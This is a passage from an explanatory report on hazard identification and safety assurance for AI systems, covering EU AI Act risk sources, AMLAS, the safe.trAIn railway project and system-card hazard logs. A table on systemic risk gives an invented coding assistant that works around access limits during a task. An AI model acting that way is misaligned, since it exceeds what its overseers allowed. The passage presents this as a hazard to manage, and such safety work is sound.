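| 15. Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | 8 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 87 | 27 | 40 | 20 |

The shares are a poor measure of what legislators cared about. Article 13 accounts for fourteen of the twenty documentation requirements largely because it spells out what the instructions for use must contain, down to the provider's contact details. Each of these items counts as one requirement, and so does the Article 15 duty to achieve an appropriate level of robustness, which can take years of work.

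To build the list, the raters wrote a short label for the risk source behind every requirement they had marked as AI risk. This gave 107 labels for 44 requirements. Seventeen of the 44 had ended up in another category after the vote, but Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues kept their labels so as not to lose anything relevant. Two researchers separately merged labels with the same meaning, dropped those they could not trace to the legal text, and settled their differences by discussion. They arrived at 40 risk sources:

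| Group | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Data and data governance | 17 | Inaccurate data labels, insufficiently representative data, harmful data bias |
| Human-AI interaction | 13 | Automation bias, unavailability of stopping functionality, overseers with too little skill |
| Technical and cybersecurity | 10 | Lack of robustness, data poisoning, bias that reinforces itself through feedback |

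Keeping the seventeen doubtful requirements made the list less dependent on the vote. For instance, the list includes insufficient traceability because of a sentence in Article 12, although the vote assigned no requirement in that article to AI risk.

The human-AI group includes hazards that a developer could not find by inspecting a model, such as automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. If a screening program is right about 99 scans in 100, a doctor may stop looking closely and miss the error in the hundredth. Better labels would reduce the program's errors, but they might also make the doctor trust it more.

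Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues call the list a minimum because Article 9 requires providers to identify the known and foreseeable risks of their system to health, safety and fundamental rights, but names no AI-specific sources of those risks. Providers have to find the sources themselves. The list contains only the 40 sources that other articles imply, so a provider that has dealt with all of them may still have broken Article 9. For example, a railway company whose detector fails in fog is not excused because the Act doesn't mention fog.

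### Application dates and changes to the law

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as CV screening, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products under its Annex I. These dates are sixteen and twelve months later than the original ones. According to the regulation's preamble, delays in preparing standards and setting up national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

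The regulation also affects three of the 40 risk sources: leakage of sensitive information, misuse of it, and unauthorised access to it. Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues derived these from Article 10(5), which let providers process sensitive personal data to detect bias if they met certain conditions. The amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) deletes that paragraph and puts the conditions in a new Article 4a. Article 10 refers to the conditions in Article 4a, so the three risk sources remain relevant, but anyone using the list to trace duties needs to update the references.

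A larger change affects who must follow the articles. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where product laws that offer equivalent or better protection may replace particular duties in Articles 9 to 15. As *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains, legislators also moved machinery out of the main system and into a part of Annex I for products governed mainly by the law of their own sector, where cars already were. The makers of a robot saw or a pedestrian detector can still use the 40 sources as a checklist, but their legal duties will come mostly from machinery and vehicle law.

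### General-purpose models

Under Article 10, a provider judges whether data are complete and representative "in view of the intended purpose". This works for a CV-screening program or a pedestrian detector. A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, may both translate letters and write software, and its developer cannot know every product that other companies will build on it. The developer therefore has no single purpose against which to judge the data, and nothing like an ODD to show which conditions the tests should cover.

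*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) is a catalogue for such models. It covers development, evaluation and deployment, with separate sections on attacks, cybersecurity, agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) and effects on society. AI Standards Lab, the group that compiled the catalogue, put it in the public domain so that people drafting standards could copy entries directly.

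Unlike Ziosi and colleagues, they treat "risk source" and "hazard" as essentially the same thing. A risk source can be a technical flaw, something a person does or fails to do, or a safety measure that does not work as planned.

Some of the entries on data would apply to any machine-learning project. People who don't know a field may define labels incorrectly or merge data in ways that make the data useless. One organisation may pass data to another without explaining how it collected them, or change their format without notice. Poor quality control may let test data leak into training.

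Other entries reflect the scale of general-purpose models. Developers train many of these models on more automatically collected web text than anyone could read, whereas a team with 20,000 street images can look at every one. The text may contain false or toxic material, or examples planted by an attacker. Strict filters remove more of this material but also discard useful data.

The catalogue by Gipiškis and colleagues also lists measures against the risks. One is synthetic data, which developers can use to create extra examples of a minority group or to avoid using sensitive records. The 24-entry list includes problems of synthetic data as a hazard. Both classifications are reasonable because the effect depends on context. Simulated wheelchair users may help a detector trained on only two real ones, but the detector may also learn to recognise the simulator's graphics. Gipiškis and colleagues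 note that some measures can themselves be sources of risk.

Gipiškis and colleagues intend the risk sources as a checklist to help teams avoid overlooking something, and warn that neither the catalogue nor anything derived from it is exhaustive. They leave each provider to judge how likely and severe a risk is, and do not prescribe when to use a measure. The catalogue has no legal force, but it could gain some influence indirectly. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to take account of the state of the art, and Gipiškis and colleagues argue that knowledge of these risk sources is already part of it. If regulators accept that, a provider would find it hard to use ignorance of a listed source as an excuse. The case for counting many of the measures as state of the art is weaker, and Gipiškis and colleagues mark some as experimental.

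### Capabilities, propensities and affordances

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, with extra duties for those that pose systemic risk. A systemic risk is one that can spread widely and threaten such things as public health, security or fundamental rights. The Act presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations pose such a risk. To help providers comply, the EU has a voluntary code of practice, which names sources of systemic risk under three broad headings. The example in the table is an invented coding assistant.

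| Heading | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | What the model can do | It can find and exploit security holes |
| Propensities | What the model tends to do | It works around access limits when they get in the way of a task |
| Affordances | What its surroundings allow it to do | A customer has connected it to live servers |

Listing a capability as a hazard departs from the earlier lists. Wrong labels and missing images make a component worse at its job, whereas the assistant finds security holes because it is good at reading code. A skill that works perfectly does not fit Schnitzer and colleagues' definition of an AI hazard. A developer also cannot always remove the skill, because programmers need it to repair the holes.

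The three kinds of source combine to create risk. An assistant with the skill to break into servers cannot do so directly if it has no connection to them, though a person could still carry out its instructions. If a customer later gives it network access, the risk rises even though the model has not changed. A provider following the code's headings therefore examines how people release and connect a model as well as how its developers trained it. The provider can decide before training which tools the model will have, but can measure what the model can do only after training. Until then, earlier models are a rough guide.

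The Commission presents the code as a practical tool comparable to a harmonised standard, but according to the European Parliament briefing, only harmonised standards give providers that follow them a legal presumption of conformity. By October 2026, the Commission had not yet requested any harmonised standards for general-purpose models.

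## Running hazard identification alongside development

A hazard list is useful only if someone reads it early enough to act on it, so Schnitzer and colleagues published their 24 entries with a process for using them, called AI Hazard Management. The team runs this process in parallel with development. At each of the five life-cycle stages, the team identifies hazards, assesses them, and treats those that are not tolerable. Schnitzer and colleagues modelled these steps on ISO 31000, a general standard for risk management, so that companies could fit the process into their existing procedures.

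### Filtering the list

The team starts each stage by filtering the 24-entry list twice. It first keeps only the entries tagged for that stage, which leaves 7, 11, 9, 6 and 7 entries in the five stages. That makes 40 checks over the life cycle, compared with 120 if the team read the full list at every stage.

Domain experts and data scientists then drop the entries that do not apply to their system. Their choice depends on both the technique and the application. A program that learns from rewards has no labels, so labeling errors do not apply to it. Discrimination is an obvious concern in software that ranks job applicants, but much less so in software that predicts when a pump will need repair.

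The team has to record and justify every hazard it includes or excludes. This matters more for exclusions, because later steps will test any hazard that stays on the list, but nobody is likely to look again at a dropped one unless the written reason turns out to be wrong.

### Assessment, treatment and re-testing

For each remaining hazard, the team chooses a way to measure it and an acceptance criterion, such as the highest tolerable rate of missed cases. Schnitzer and colleagues want both business representatives and technical staff to take part, because the criterion depends on the consequences of an error. A missed case may do far more damage in medical software than in software that sorts job applications, so the two may need different limits on the same metric. For procedural hazards, a colleague's review replaces the metric.

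If a result is not tolerable, the data scientists and domain experts choose and apply a remedy, then retest for the hazard they treated and anything else the remedy could have affected. The cycle ends when the component meets every criterion or the team concludes that it cannot.

When a component cannot meet a criterion, the process requires the team to notify the developer and add safeguards. Notifying the developer achieves little if the developer ran the tests. Schnitzer and colleagues also do not specify the safeguards or say who may decide to release the component anyway. The American military standard is stricter on this point, because its hazard tracking system must record who accepted any remaining risk. An AI team could easily add this to its own records.

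### The power-grid fault detector

Schnitzer and colleagues illustrate the process with a neural network that detects high-impedance ground faults in power grids. In such a fault, a live line touches something that conducts poorly, such as a tree or dry ground. Little current flows, so even specialists find the fault hard to identify, but it can start a wildfire. When the network detects a fault from voltage and current measurements over time, it alerts a person, who decides what to do.

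Schnitzer and colleagues simulated the process for this case rather than recording a team's use of it. To work out what a team would decide, they interviewed the project's lead data scientist and domain expert in three sessions totalling four hours. They show the results for four of the 24 hazards and give no thresholds or test scores.

They ruled out discriminative data bias because the data contain only voltages and currents. This may be too hasty, because faults affect the people who live along the lines. If most of the training data came from modern city networks, the detector might miss more faults in poorer rural districts with older equipment. A team could address this under insufficient data representation, but only if someone thought of it. Because the justification is written down, a reviewer can at least dispute the specific reason given.

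When Schnitzer and colleagues examined lack of robustness as a hazard, they considered deliberate attacks extremely unlikely because of the effort involved, and concentrated on noisy measurements. Data scientists and domain experts would create disturbed versions of the data, mainly by simulation, and set the largest tolerable drop in performance. If the drop exceeded this limit, they would retrain the network on disturbed data, then measure its robustness and overall performance again.

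A hypothetical example shows why the team needs both measurements. Suppose the team requires the network to detect at least 950 of 1,000 faults in the original recordings, and requires that the number detected drop by no more than 50 in the noisy versions.

| | Detected in original recordings | Detected in noisy versions | Drop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 970 | 850 | 120 | The drop is too large |
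| After retraining | 940 | 910 | 30 | The network misses too many faults in the original recordings |

Retraining solved one problem and caused another, so the team has to try a different remedy. A limit on the drop would not be enough by itself, because a network that detects only 400 faults with or without noise has a drop of zero and would meet the limit.

Transparency to users stayed on the list because people cannot follow how the network reaches its outputs, and a decision based on those outputs could shut down the grid. Schnitzer and colleagues propose a dashboard that reports each detected fault and shows the input data behind it. This probably helps less than they suggest, because if specialists struggle to identify these faults, an operator looking at the same data may not be able to tell a real fault from a false alarm. The dashboard also won't alert the operator to faults the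 network misses.

To address data drift, they planned to retrain locally before any move to another grid and to compare training and operating data periodically. If the two differed significantly, they would take countermeasures such as further retraining.

The case showed that people who know a project can answer the questions the process raises, and that the answers lead to concrete plans. Schnitzer and colleagues conclude that it showed the framework's effectiveness, but four hours of interviews cannot establish that.

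### Hazards that the stage filter raises too late

The list tags data drift only for monitoring and maintenance, so a team that applied the filter strictly would not discuss it until after release. That may be too late for the plan in the power-grid case, which is to compare recent measurements with the training data. The plan works only if the team has kept the training data and the devices in the grid can record measurements and send them back. If the devices chosen during scoping have no data link, the team may have to replace them.

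Robustness has a milder version of the same problem. The list tags it for the modelling stage, but the best time to collect noisy recordings is while the team is collecting the rest of its data.

A simple remedy is to read all 24 entries once during scoping and note the earliest decision that affects each one. This adds 17 checks to the original 40.

### Treatments that make other hazards worse

Treatments that make a model more robust can have side effects besides lower accuracy. In adversarial training, for example, developers train a model on inputs altered to mislead it. *Amulet* (2025), which presents a software library for testing such side effects, warns that this method can also increase privacy and fairness risks.

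Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023) conjecture in *SoK*, a survey of these side effects, that overfitting and memorisation underlie them. Suppose an attacker wants to know whether a patient's record was in a model's training data. The attacker can give the model the record and see whether its output is unusually confident, which is more likely if the model has memorised the record. A treatment therefore helps the attacker if it makes the model memorise more, and protects the patient if it makes the model memorise less. Duddu and colleagues used their conjecture to predict two unexplored side effects, and their experiments confirmed both.

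The stage filter can hide such side effects. Adversarial training takes place during modelling, but the list tags discriminative data bias and harm to data privacy only for the data stage. Schnitzer and colleagues ask for an analysis of trade-offs before treatment and a re-test afterwards. That analysis should cover the whole list, because a team that considered only the nine entries for modelling would overlook both risks that *Amulet* mentions.

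Testing all 276 pairs of the 24 hazards would take a lot of work. The conjecture suggests starting with hazards that depend on how closely a model fits its training data. This guidance is only rough because, according to *Amulet*, no one has comprehensively evaluated how factors such as model size and the amount of data influence the side effects.

### What AMLAS requires at each stage

AI Hazard Management starts from root causes inside the component, whereas a process from the University of York starts from the hazards of the whole system. In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) trace the safety requirements from a system hazard analysis through six stages. Each stage ends with a written argument that its results are sufficient. Together, these arguments and their evidence form a safety case for the component.

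| Stage | What the team does | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety scoping | Decides which system safety requirements the component must help to meet, taking account of its surroundings, backup systems and human operators | The requirements allocated to the component |
| 2. Safety requirements | Translates these into requirements for the model, always including performance and robustness | The model's requirements and the results of an expert review or simulation |
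| 3. Data management | Specifies, collects and checks data for development, internal testing and verification | Data requirements and their justification, a log of how the team produced the data, and the results of the checks |
| 4. Model learning | Trains candidate models, tests them and selects one | A log of key decisions and the internal test results |
| 5. Model verification | Checks the selected model against every safety requirement, independently of the developers | The results and a log of how the team kept verification data away from the developers |
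| 6. Model deployment | Builds the model into the system and tests it in realistic scenarios | Predicted erroneous behaviour and the results of the integration tests |

The team sets robustness requirements in the second stage, so it knows which disturbances matter before it collects any data. The data must then be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Hawkins and colleagues illustrate completeness with a system that recognises 43 types of road sign at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and with eight degrees of obstruction, which gives 43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856 combinations. A check might find that the data has no picture of a half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain early in the morning. Complete coverage is usually impossible, so the team has to explain why such a gap does not endanger anyone.

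Accuracy requirements can cover the labelling method as well as the labels. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of eye scans in which three specialists first labelled images by majority vote and then settled disagreements by adjudication. The same model made 30% fewer errors with the adjudicated labels.

The rule about verification data addresses a problem that could arise in the power-grid case. If the same simulator produced the noise for both retraining and testing, the detector might learn only that simulator's noise. A test by an independent team using its own recordings would be better.

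If no model meets the requirements in internal testing, Hawkins and colleagues require the team to return to the data stage, the requirements stage or both. If the team weakens a requirement so that a model can pass, it must validate the new requirement against the system's safety requirements. For example, accepting a weaker pedestrian detector might mean lowering the car's top speed.

The deployment stage gives some content to the "additional safeguards" that AI Hazard Management leaves open. The system has to remain acceptably safe when the model makes the errors the team has predicted. One example is a pedestrian detector that is right about 80% of the time, in a car that goes by the majority result from several consecutive images. With five images and independent errors, the majority would be right with probability

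0.8⁵ + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² ≈ 0.94.

However, consecutive images are nearly identical, so the detector will often make the same mistake in all five. The real improvement is likely to be smaller, and the team would have to measure it.

*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts AMLAS to programs that learn from rewards. The 24-entry list barely covers these programs. They generate their own data by trying out actions, usually in a simulator, so the data stage produces plans for training, internal testing and verification instead of three data sets.

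Imrie and colleagues use the example of a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach a destination without hitting an obstacle or spending too long in unsafe zones. A HAZOP during scoping found that about 20 time steps in those zones could put the goods at substantial risk. They turned this into a requirement and told the engineers that it conflicted with reaching the destination, since the quickest route may lead through a zone. The engineers therefore knew about the trade-off before they designed the reward. In AI Hazard Management, a team may discover a trade-off only when it chooses a treatment.

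AMLAS has also been used more in practice. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) reports applications in healthcare, cars and aerospace. The paper mainly covers conventional components such as image classifiers, not generative AI.

The main weakness of AMLAS is that it depends on the system hazard analysis. Hawkins and colleagues explicitly assume that the incoming safety requirements are correct, although they ask engineers to report any new failure modes to the system analysts. If the analysts never considered that a car might stop on a motorway because of a sign meant for an exit, a detector could meet all its requirements and still cause a crash. A list of root causes would not reveal this hazard either, but it could help a team using AMLAS think of problems with its data and model. Schnitzer and colleagues add that safety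 cases do not fully cover legal, economic or reputational risks, which their own process can include.

### Turning hazard scenarios into training data

Hazard analysis can also supply the data from which a model learns. Odinokov and Yavorskiy (2026), in *A Hazard-Informed Data Pipeline for Robotics Physical Safety*, propose five steps for doing this and apply them to a humanoid robot that puts objects on tables in a kindergarten:

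1. List everything worth protecting, including the children, the staff, the robot, the furniture and the kindergarten's reputation.
2. List how each of these could be exposed to harm. For example, an object could fall on a child.
3. Describe specific scenarios. The robot puts a can 2 cm from the edge of a table, a child bumps the table, and the can falls.
4. Build a simulated classroom and generate scenes with different tables, cans and lighting. Label a placement safe if the can is more than 10 cm from the edge, and a violation if it is closer.
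5. Fine-tune the robot's models on these scenes so that the robot detects table edges reliably and overrides any plan that would break the 10 cm rule.

Odinokov and Yavorskiy forbid filtering or ranking in the first step, whereas AI Hazard Management begins by filtering. Their rule guards against excluding something too early by mistake, as may have happened in the power-grid case. It also creates a lot of work, because they want simulated data for every scenario that follows from the list.

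The simulator provides the can's exact position, which avoids the errors that human annotators make. But the labels can still be wrong if the rule is wrong. Odinokov and Yavorskiy take the 10 cm minimum from the kindergarten's policy and do not test whether it is enough. A can 11 cm from the edge counts as safe even if a small child could reach it and pull it down.

They report no experiments, so we don't know whether a robot trained this way would drop fewer objects near children. The simulated scenes could also differ too much from a real classroom, a hazard the 24-entry list includes under synthetic data.

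The further proposal that regulators could use the fine-tuning data sets as tests is harder to defend, because the robot might pass by having memorised the scenes. Regulators could reuse the scenarios, but they would need new scenes, preferably from a different simulator or a real room.

### System cards with a running hazard log

The kindergarten pipeline is mainly for work before release, but developers can keep a hazard log in a system card for as long as the product is in use. System cards, which developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish for their main models, describe an AI system's uses, test results and limitations. In *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues at the software company Red Hat observe that few cards record problems and repairs after release. They propose a card with a hazard log, an estimate of each hazard's probability, a description of the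 safeguards, and a history of changes.

Each hazard on the card gets an identifier like the ones security engineers use for software vulnerabilities. The team's build software would generate much of the card automatically and publish it in a form that other programs can read. A company could then set up a release gate, a program that blocks a new version if, for example, the card lists a hazard without a mitigation status. Sidhpurwala and colleagues have written demonstration code for generating the cards but do not report a trial in a working product.

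They illustrate the log with an invented health chatbot. Monitoring picks up a rise in complaints, and staff find that users can get dangerous medical advice by asking about celebrity wellness trends. The safety team records the problem as ASH-2025-0142, where ASH stands for AI Safety Hazard. Engineers make a separate checking model more sensitive to such questions and instruct the chatbot to refer users to a medical professional. The company then publishes version 1.3 of the card, which lists the hazard, the changes and the affected components.

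Unlike the 24-item list, this log records ways of making the chatbot misbehave. Schnitzer and colleagues would ask what in the training or design made each one possible. If the engineers don't know the root cause, they may block questions about celebrities and later find that questions about athletes cause the same misbehavior. The log should link each incident to its suspected causes so that the next team can look for them before release.

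No central body exists to assign hazard identifiers, so each company would number its own hazards. Sidhpurwala and colleagues admit that this could lead to overlapping numbers and confusion about which products a hazard affects, but they consider this system better than having no identifiers.

The release gate described above checks only that a hazard has a status, not that the safeguard works. A team under time pressure could enter "mitigated" without running a test. In the chatbot's change history, version 1.2 adjusted the model's parameters to make it faster and is recorded as affecting no safety components. But changing a model's parameters can change its answers, including its medical advice, even if nobody touches the safeguards, so a release like this might pass the gate with a new problem. A better gate would require new test results for every hazard the change could affect, which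 applies the re-testing rule from AI Hazard Management to each release.

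## Turning a listed hazard into a requirement that can be checked

Before a team marks "lack of robustness" as mitigated in its hazard log, it should decide what evidence would justify that entry. Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues published a method for deciding this, called the Landscape of AI Safety Concerns, in December 2024. It comes from safe.trAIn, a German research project on driverless regional trains that Siemens led from January 2022 to March 2025.

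### What an assurance case is

The method produces evidence for an assurance case. ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-1 describes this as an auditable document with a top-level claim, a systematic argument for it, the underlying evidence, and the assumptions behind it. In an assurance case about safety, called a safety case, the claim might be that a train stops for people on the track. The argument would divide this into smaller claims, for example that the software recognises people in rain. A test report might support that claim, on the assumption that the test images resemble real rain. Anyone who doubts the conclusion can point to the step they dispute. Engineers often draw the argument as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, with the main goal at the top and the evidence at the bottom.

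*Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug*, Siemens Mobility's final report by Meller, Waschulzik and Weiß, describes safety cases on two levels. The case for the whole system follows the railway standard EN 50129, with added parts on AI. The cases for individual AI components follow the Landscape's list of safety concerns, and their results feed into the system's case. The Landscape therefore supplies only part of the safety argument. The project also relied on varied sensors and algorithms that could make up for one another's weaknesses, on system tests, and on monitoring in operation.

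For obstacle detection as a whole, the project's safety experts set a target of at most a 1% probability of failure on demand:

probability of failure on demand = 1 − recall,

where recall is the share of dangerous obstacles that the system detects. They counted failures per obstacle, not per hour, because regional trains rarely meet such obstacles. To show this by testing alone with 95% confidence, a team would need 299 independent encounters without a miss, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. With one miss, it would need 473.

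### The four steps

1. Select the concerns that are relevant to the system, starting from a published list and adding any that the team has found itself.
2. Break each concern into goals for this particular system, until a measurement would mean something. Nobody can measure robustness in general, but a team can measure how well a detector works in heavy rain.
3. Write verifiable requirements for each goal. The evidence must show each one to be either met or not met.
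4. Apply measurements and remedies at the appropriate life-cycle stages, and repeat until the component meets every requirement.

In safe.trAIn, part of the fourth step was automatic. When developers changed a model, software could rerun the tests and update the affected parts of the safety case.

Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues call AMLAS, the York process, generic because it does not assume any particular weakness of AI, whereas their own method starts from known weaknesses. The two are compatible, and the project's development process drew on both.

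### The track detector and how to score it

The worked example is a neural network that marks each pixel of a camera image as track or not track. The train's software uses the result to work out the space the train is about to pass through. If the network marks the wrong track, the software may detect a person in the train's path but treat them as standing safely to one side.

Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues score the network by intersection over union (IoU). This is the number of pixels marked as track in both the network's output and the label, divided by the number marked as track in at least one of them. If each has 1,000 track pixels and 800 are in both, the IoU is 800 / 1,200, or about 0.67. A perfect match scores 1. The percentage of correct pixels would be far less informative, because most of the image is background. In an image of 100,000 pixels, the same output would be 99.6%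 correct.

A network can get a high IoU even if it misses distant track, because tracks narrow with distance and almost all the track pixels belong to the stretch just in front of the train. If one camera sees a straight, level line from 10 metres ahead, less than 1% of the track pixels lie beyond 100 metres. A network that missed all the track beyond that distance could still score 0.99. Yet the required detection range was 600 metres, according to *Verbundprojekt safe.trAIn*, the final report by TÜV NORD, a testing organisation that took part in the project. A separate score for distant track would reveal such a failure.

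### Requirements for inaccurate labels

For wrong labels, Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues set three goals and derived five requirements.

| Goal | Requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A sound labelling process | The process follows quality guidelines | Documentation |
| A sound labelling process | Annotators know the guidelines | A knowledge test |
| Known accuracy and effect of the labels | Inspectors have reviewed more than x% of the labels | A review report |
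| Known accuracy and effect of the labels | Wrong labels change performance by no more than a set amount | A sensitivity analysis |
| Automatic detection of wrong labels | Staff correct or exclude every image whose estimated label accuracy is below a threshold | Confident Learning, a statistical method for finding suspect labels |

For the sensitivity analysis, the team trains the same kind of model twice, once with accurate labels and once with deliberately damaged ones. It then tests both models on separate images with accurate labels. The requirement is

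|PI(F_acc, D_test) − PI(F_inacc, D_test)| ≤ ε.

F_acc and F_inacc are the two models, D_test is the test set, and PI is the performance indicator, here the mean IoU. The team sets ε, the largest tolerable difference, in advance. The figures below are invented, with ε set to 0.02.

| Damage to the labels | Mean IoU, accurate labels | Mean IoU, damaged labels | Difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
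| Track edges shifted at random by a few pixels | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.01 | Pass |
| Track left unmarked wherever plants partly cover it | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 | Fail |

The team could accept slightly untidy edges but would have to find and correct the unmarked track. Each result covers only the kind and amount of damage that the team tried. It also comes from two trial models, so it applies to the real model only if the developers train that model the same way.

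The review requirement is too weak. Suppose inspectors review 20% of the labels, find a third of them wrong, and correct those. This meets the requirement if x is 15, even though about a third of the remaining labels are probably wrong too. A maximum error rate in the sample would be more useful than a minimum sample size.

### Requirements for synthetic data

Accidents on railways are rare, so developers have few real pictures of the situations that matter most and may use simulated ones. The concern is the reality gap, meaning that a network may handle simulated images differently from real ones. The first requirement compares the model's performance on the two kinds:

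|PI(D_real) − PI(D_synth)| ≤ ε.

Because of the absolute value, a model that does much better on real images also fails. This is reasonable because a large gap in either direction makes the simulated images a poor substitute. But a model that scores 0.40 on one set and 0.41 on the other passes easily, so the team also needs to set a minimum score.

The two sets must also be alike in other respects. If the real images contain more fog, the formula partly measures the effect of fog. Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues considered performance alone insufficient because the comparison depends so heavily on the chosen data. They therefore added a second requirement about what happens inside the network. Each image produces a pattern of activity in the network's artificial neurons. The team records these patterns for both sets and calculates the distance Δ between their distributions:

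Δ(P_real, P_synth) ≤ ε,

with a separate threshold. A large distance suggests that the network processes simulated scenes in a different way, even if its scores are similar.

Neither formula solves the original problem. If there are hardly any real pictures of people lying on the track, the team can compare real and simulated images only for ordinary scenes. A small gap in those scenes does not show that the simulated accidents are realistic.

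### Requirements for robustness

Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues divide robustness into deliberate attacks, disturbances that follow from the operational design domain (ODD), and disturbances nobody has thought of. Their only requirement for attacks is that experts in safety, AI and railways approve the written argument for excluding them. Meller and colleagues, however, require railway AI to resist attacks. It is best to record the exclusion as an assumption that someone has to revisit if the threat changes.

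For the known disturbances, the requirement is

PI(D_i) ≥ v_i for every condition i.

D_i is a set of images showing condition i, such as bad weather or dirt on the lens, and v_i is the minimum score the network must reach on that set. The team sets each minimum according to how likely and how serious the condition is. A high score in sunshine cannot offset a low one in fog, as it could if the scores were averaged. For the unknown disturbances, the team searches for new conditions in which the network performs poorly and applies a minimum score to those images too.

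Testing conditions separately can miss combinations, such as fog with a dirty lens. Thomas and Conrad (2025), in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, discuss dividing the ODD more finely into many "micro-ODDs", each with its own requirement, training data and tests. This makes the requirements easier to trace and check, but the number of requirements grows quickly. Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues name six kinds of condition. If each is simply present or absent, there are 64 combinations, and showing that the system meets the 1% target in each would take more than 19,000 encounters in total without a miss.

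### Requirements for design decisions

Under AI Hazard Management, a second person reviews the developers' written reasons for their choice of model. Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues make this stricter by requiring at least n independent experts to review and approve the reasons. The team sets n according to how critical the application is. Like the numerical requirements, this one can then be checked with a yes or no.

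The wording leaves a loophole because it counts approvals but not refusals. Suppose n is 3 and each expert independently has a 30% chance of wrongly approving a bad design. If the team asks exactly three experts, the probability that all three approve is 0.3³, or about 3%. If it asks ten and reports only three approvals, the probability of getting at least three is about 62%. The team should therefore name the reviewers in advance and record every verdict. Experts who trained together may also share the same blind spots, which would raise the probability that all three approve a bad design above 3%.

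### Limits of the method

The thresholds in these formulas rest on expert judgement. Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues say that there is no general rule for setting them, and that a fixed threshold for one component can create false confidence because its effect on the whole system may be unclear. For instance, nobody has shown what mean IoU the track detector needs for the train to miss at most 1% of obstacles. Human performance is also hard to use as a benchmark. Thomas and Conrad report that simply assuming one driver error per thousand hours leads to demanding targets, whereas a recent study found that drivers can avoid only 30% of collisions with obstacles even in good visibility.

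Choosing what to measure takes judgement too. The project assembled 20 metrics, but in *safe.trAIn*, the Fraunhofer institutes' final report, Weiß, Drabek and colleagues found no established way to tell whether a given set of metrics is enough to assess a property such as explainability.

Breaking a concern into goals can also leave part of it out, as Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the labelling guideline wrongly tells annotators to leave out overgrown track. The annotators can know the guideline perfectly, inspectors can confirm that the labels follow it, and the software will find no inconsistencies. The sensitivity analysis will not help if its "accurate" labels follow the same guideline. The team would meet all five label requirements with systematically wrong labels.

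Meeting every requirement does not establish how likely harm is. Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues claim only that it strengthens confidence in the safety case, and they do not claim that their example metrics are sufficient even for the three concerns they worked through.

### The full list applied to obstacle detection

*Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025) reports how the method worked for the train's obstacle detection, with a list of 22 concerns.

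| Outcome | Number | Concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Metrics or tests can show mitigation | 9 | Over- and underfitting, explainability, robustness, data bias, labels, data representation, data splitting, hardware, operational data |
| Reviews, documentation or established practice can show it | 8 | ODD, performance requirements, development documentation, transparency, data source, data understanding, design choices, integration |
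| The project could not show it | 4 | Synthetic data, corner cases, uncertainty, data drift |
| Not relevant | 1 | Concept drift |

The four gaps have different causes. Zeller and Schnitzer knew of no publication that adequately shows the absence of problems with synthetic data. For corner cases, they lacked methods to find them and to recognise unfamiliar scenes reliably in operation. The project did not work on uncertainty or try existing methods for detecting drift.

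The gap in synthetic data also weakens the robustness entry in the first row. The robustness tests use real images that engineers have altered to imitate darkness or rain, and those images need the same justification as any other synthetic data. Until someone can provide it, a good robustness score shows only how the network handles simulated darkness or rain.

Zeller and Schnitzer's reason for dismissing concept drift is also doubtful. They argue that obstacles will not change much because humans will not evolve during a train's lifetime. But a change in how people look would be data drift. Concept drift would occur if, for example, the railway widened the zone in which a person counts as an obstacle.

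### The assessors' verdict

Three TÜV testing organisations took part in the project and assessed its safety case as an exercise. Meller and colleagues report that the assessors found the approach plausible, with reservations because the system was a prototype. Röhrig (2025) is more critical in *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht*, the final report from TÜV Rheinland. According to the report, the project had not fully proved that its measures worked. The choice of acceptance criteria and thresholds was not yet convincing, and neither was the evidence that the tests were representative and statistically significant. In first tests, the system did not detect obstacles well enough for its intended use.

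Röhrig still considers the basic method promising, if engineers apply it more thoroughly and precisely. TÜV NORD reached a similar conclusion and judged the safety evidence less mature than is normal for conventional software. Late delivery of test data had delayed the assessment, so some of the weaknesses may be due to the project's schedule. The thresholds are a more fundamental problem, because the method has experts set them, and assessors then have to evaluate those experts' judgement.

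### Whether anyone can show that a concern is absent

Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues describe the aim as demonstrating the absence of safety concerns. This is possible for a few concerns. For example, a team can rule out problems with synthetic data by not using any, and a program can check whether any test image is also in the training set.

For most of the others, "absence" is too strong a claim. A robustness test can reveal a weakness, but passing it shows only that the network reached a chosen score on a sample of images. A minimum IoU of 0.85 allows for some error. Meller and colleagues consider it unrealistic to fully explain the system's behaviour from input to output, so some concerns are bound to remain. Röhrig adds that analysis cannot reveal the systematic errors of learned components as it can in conventional software. Engineers have to find them by testing, and no test programme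 covers every scenario.

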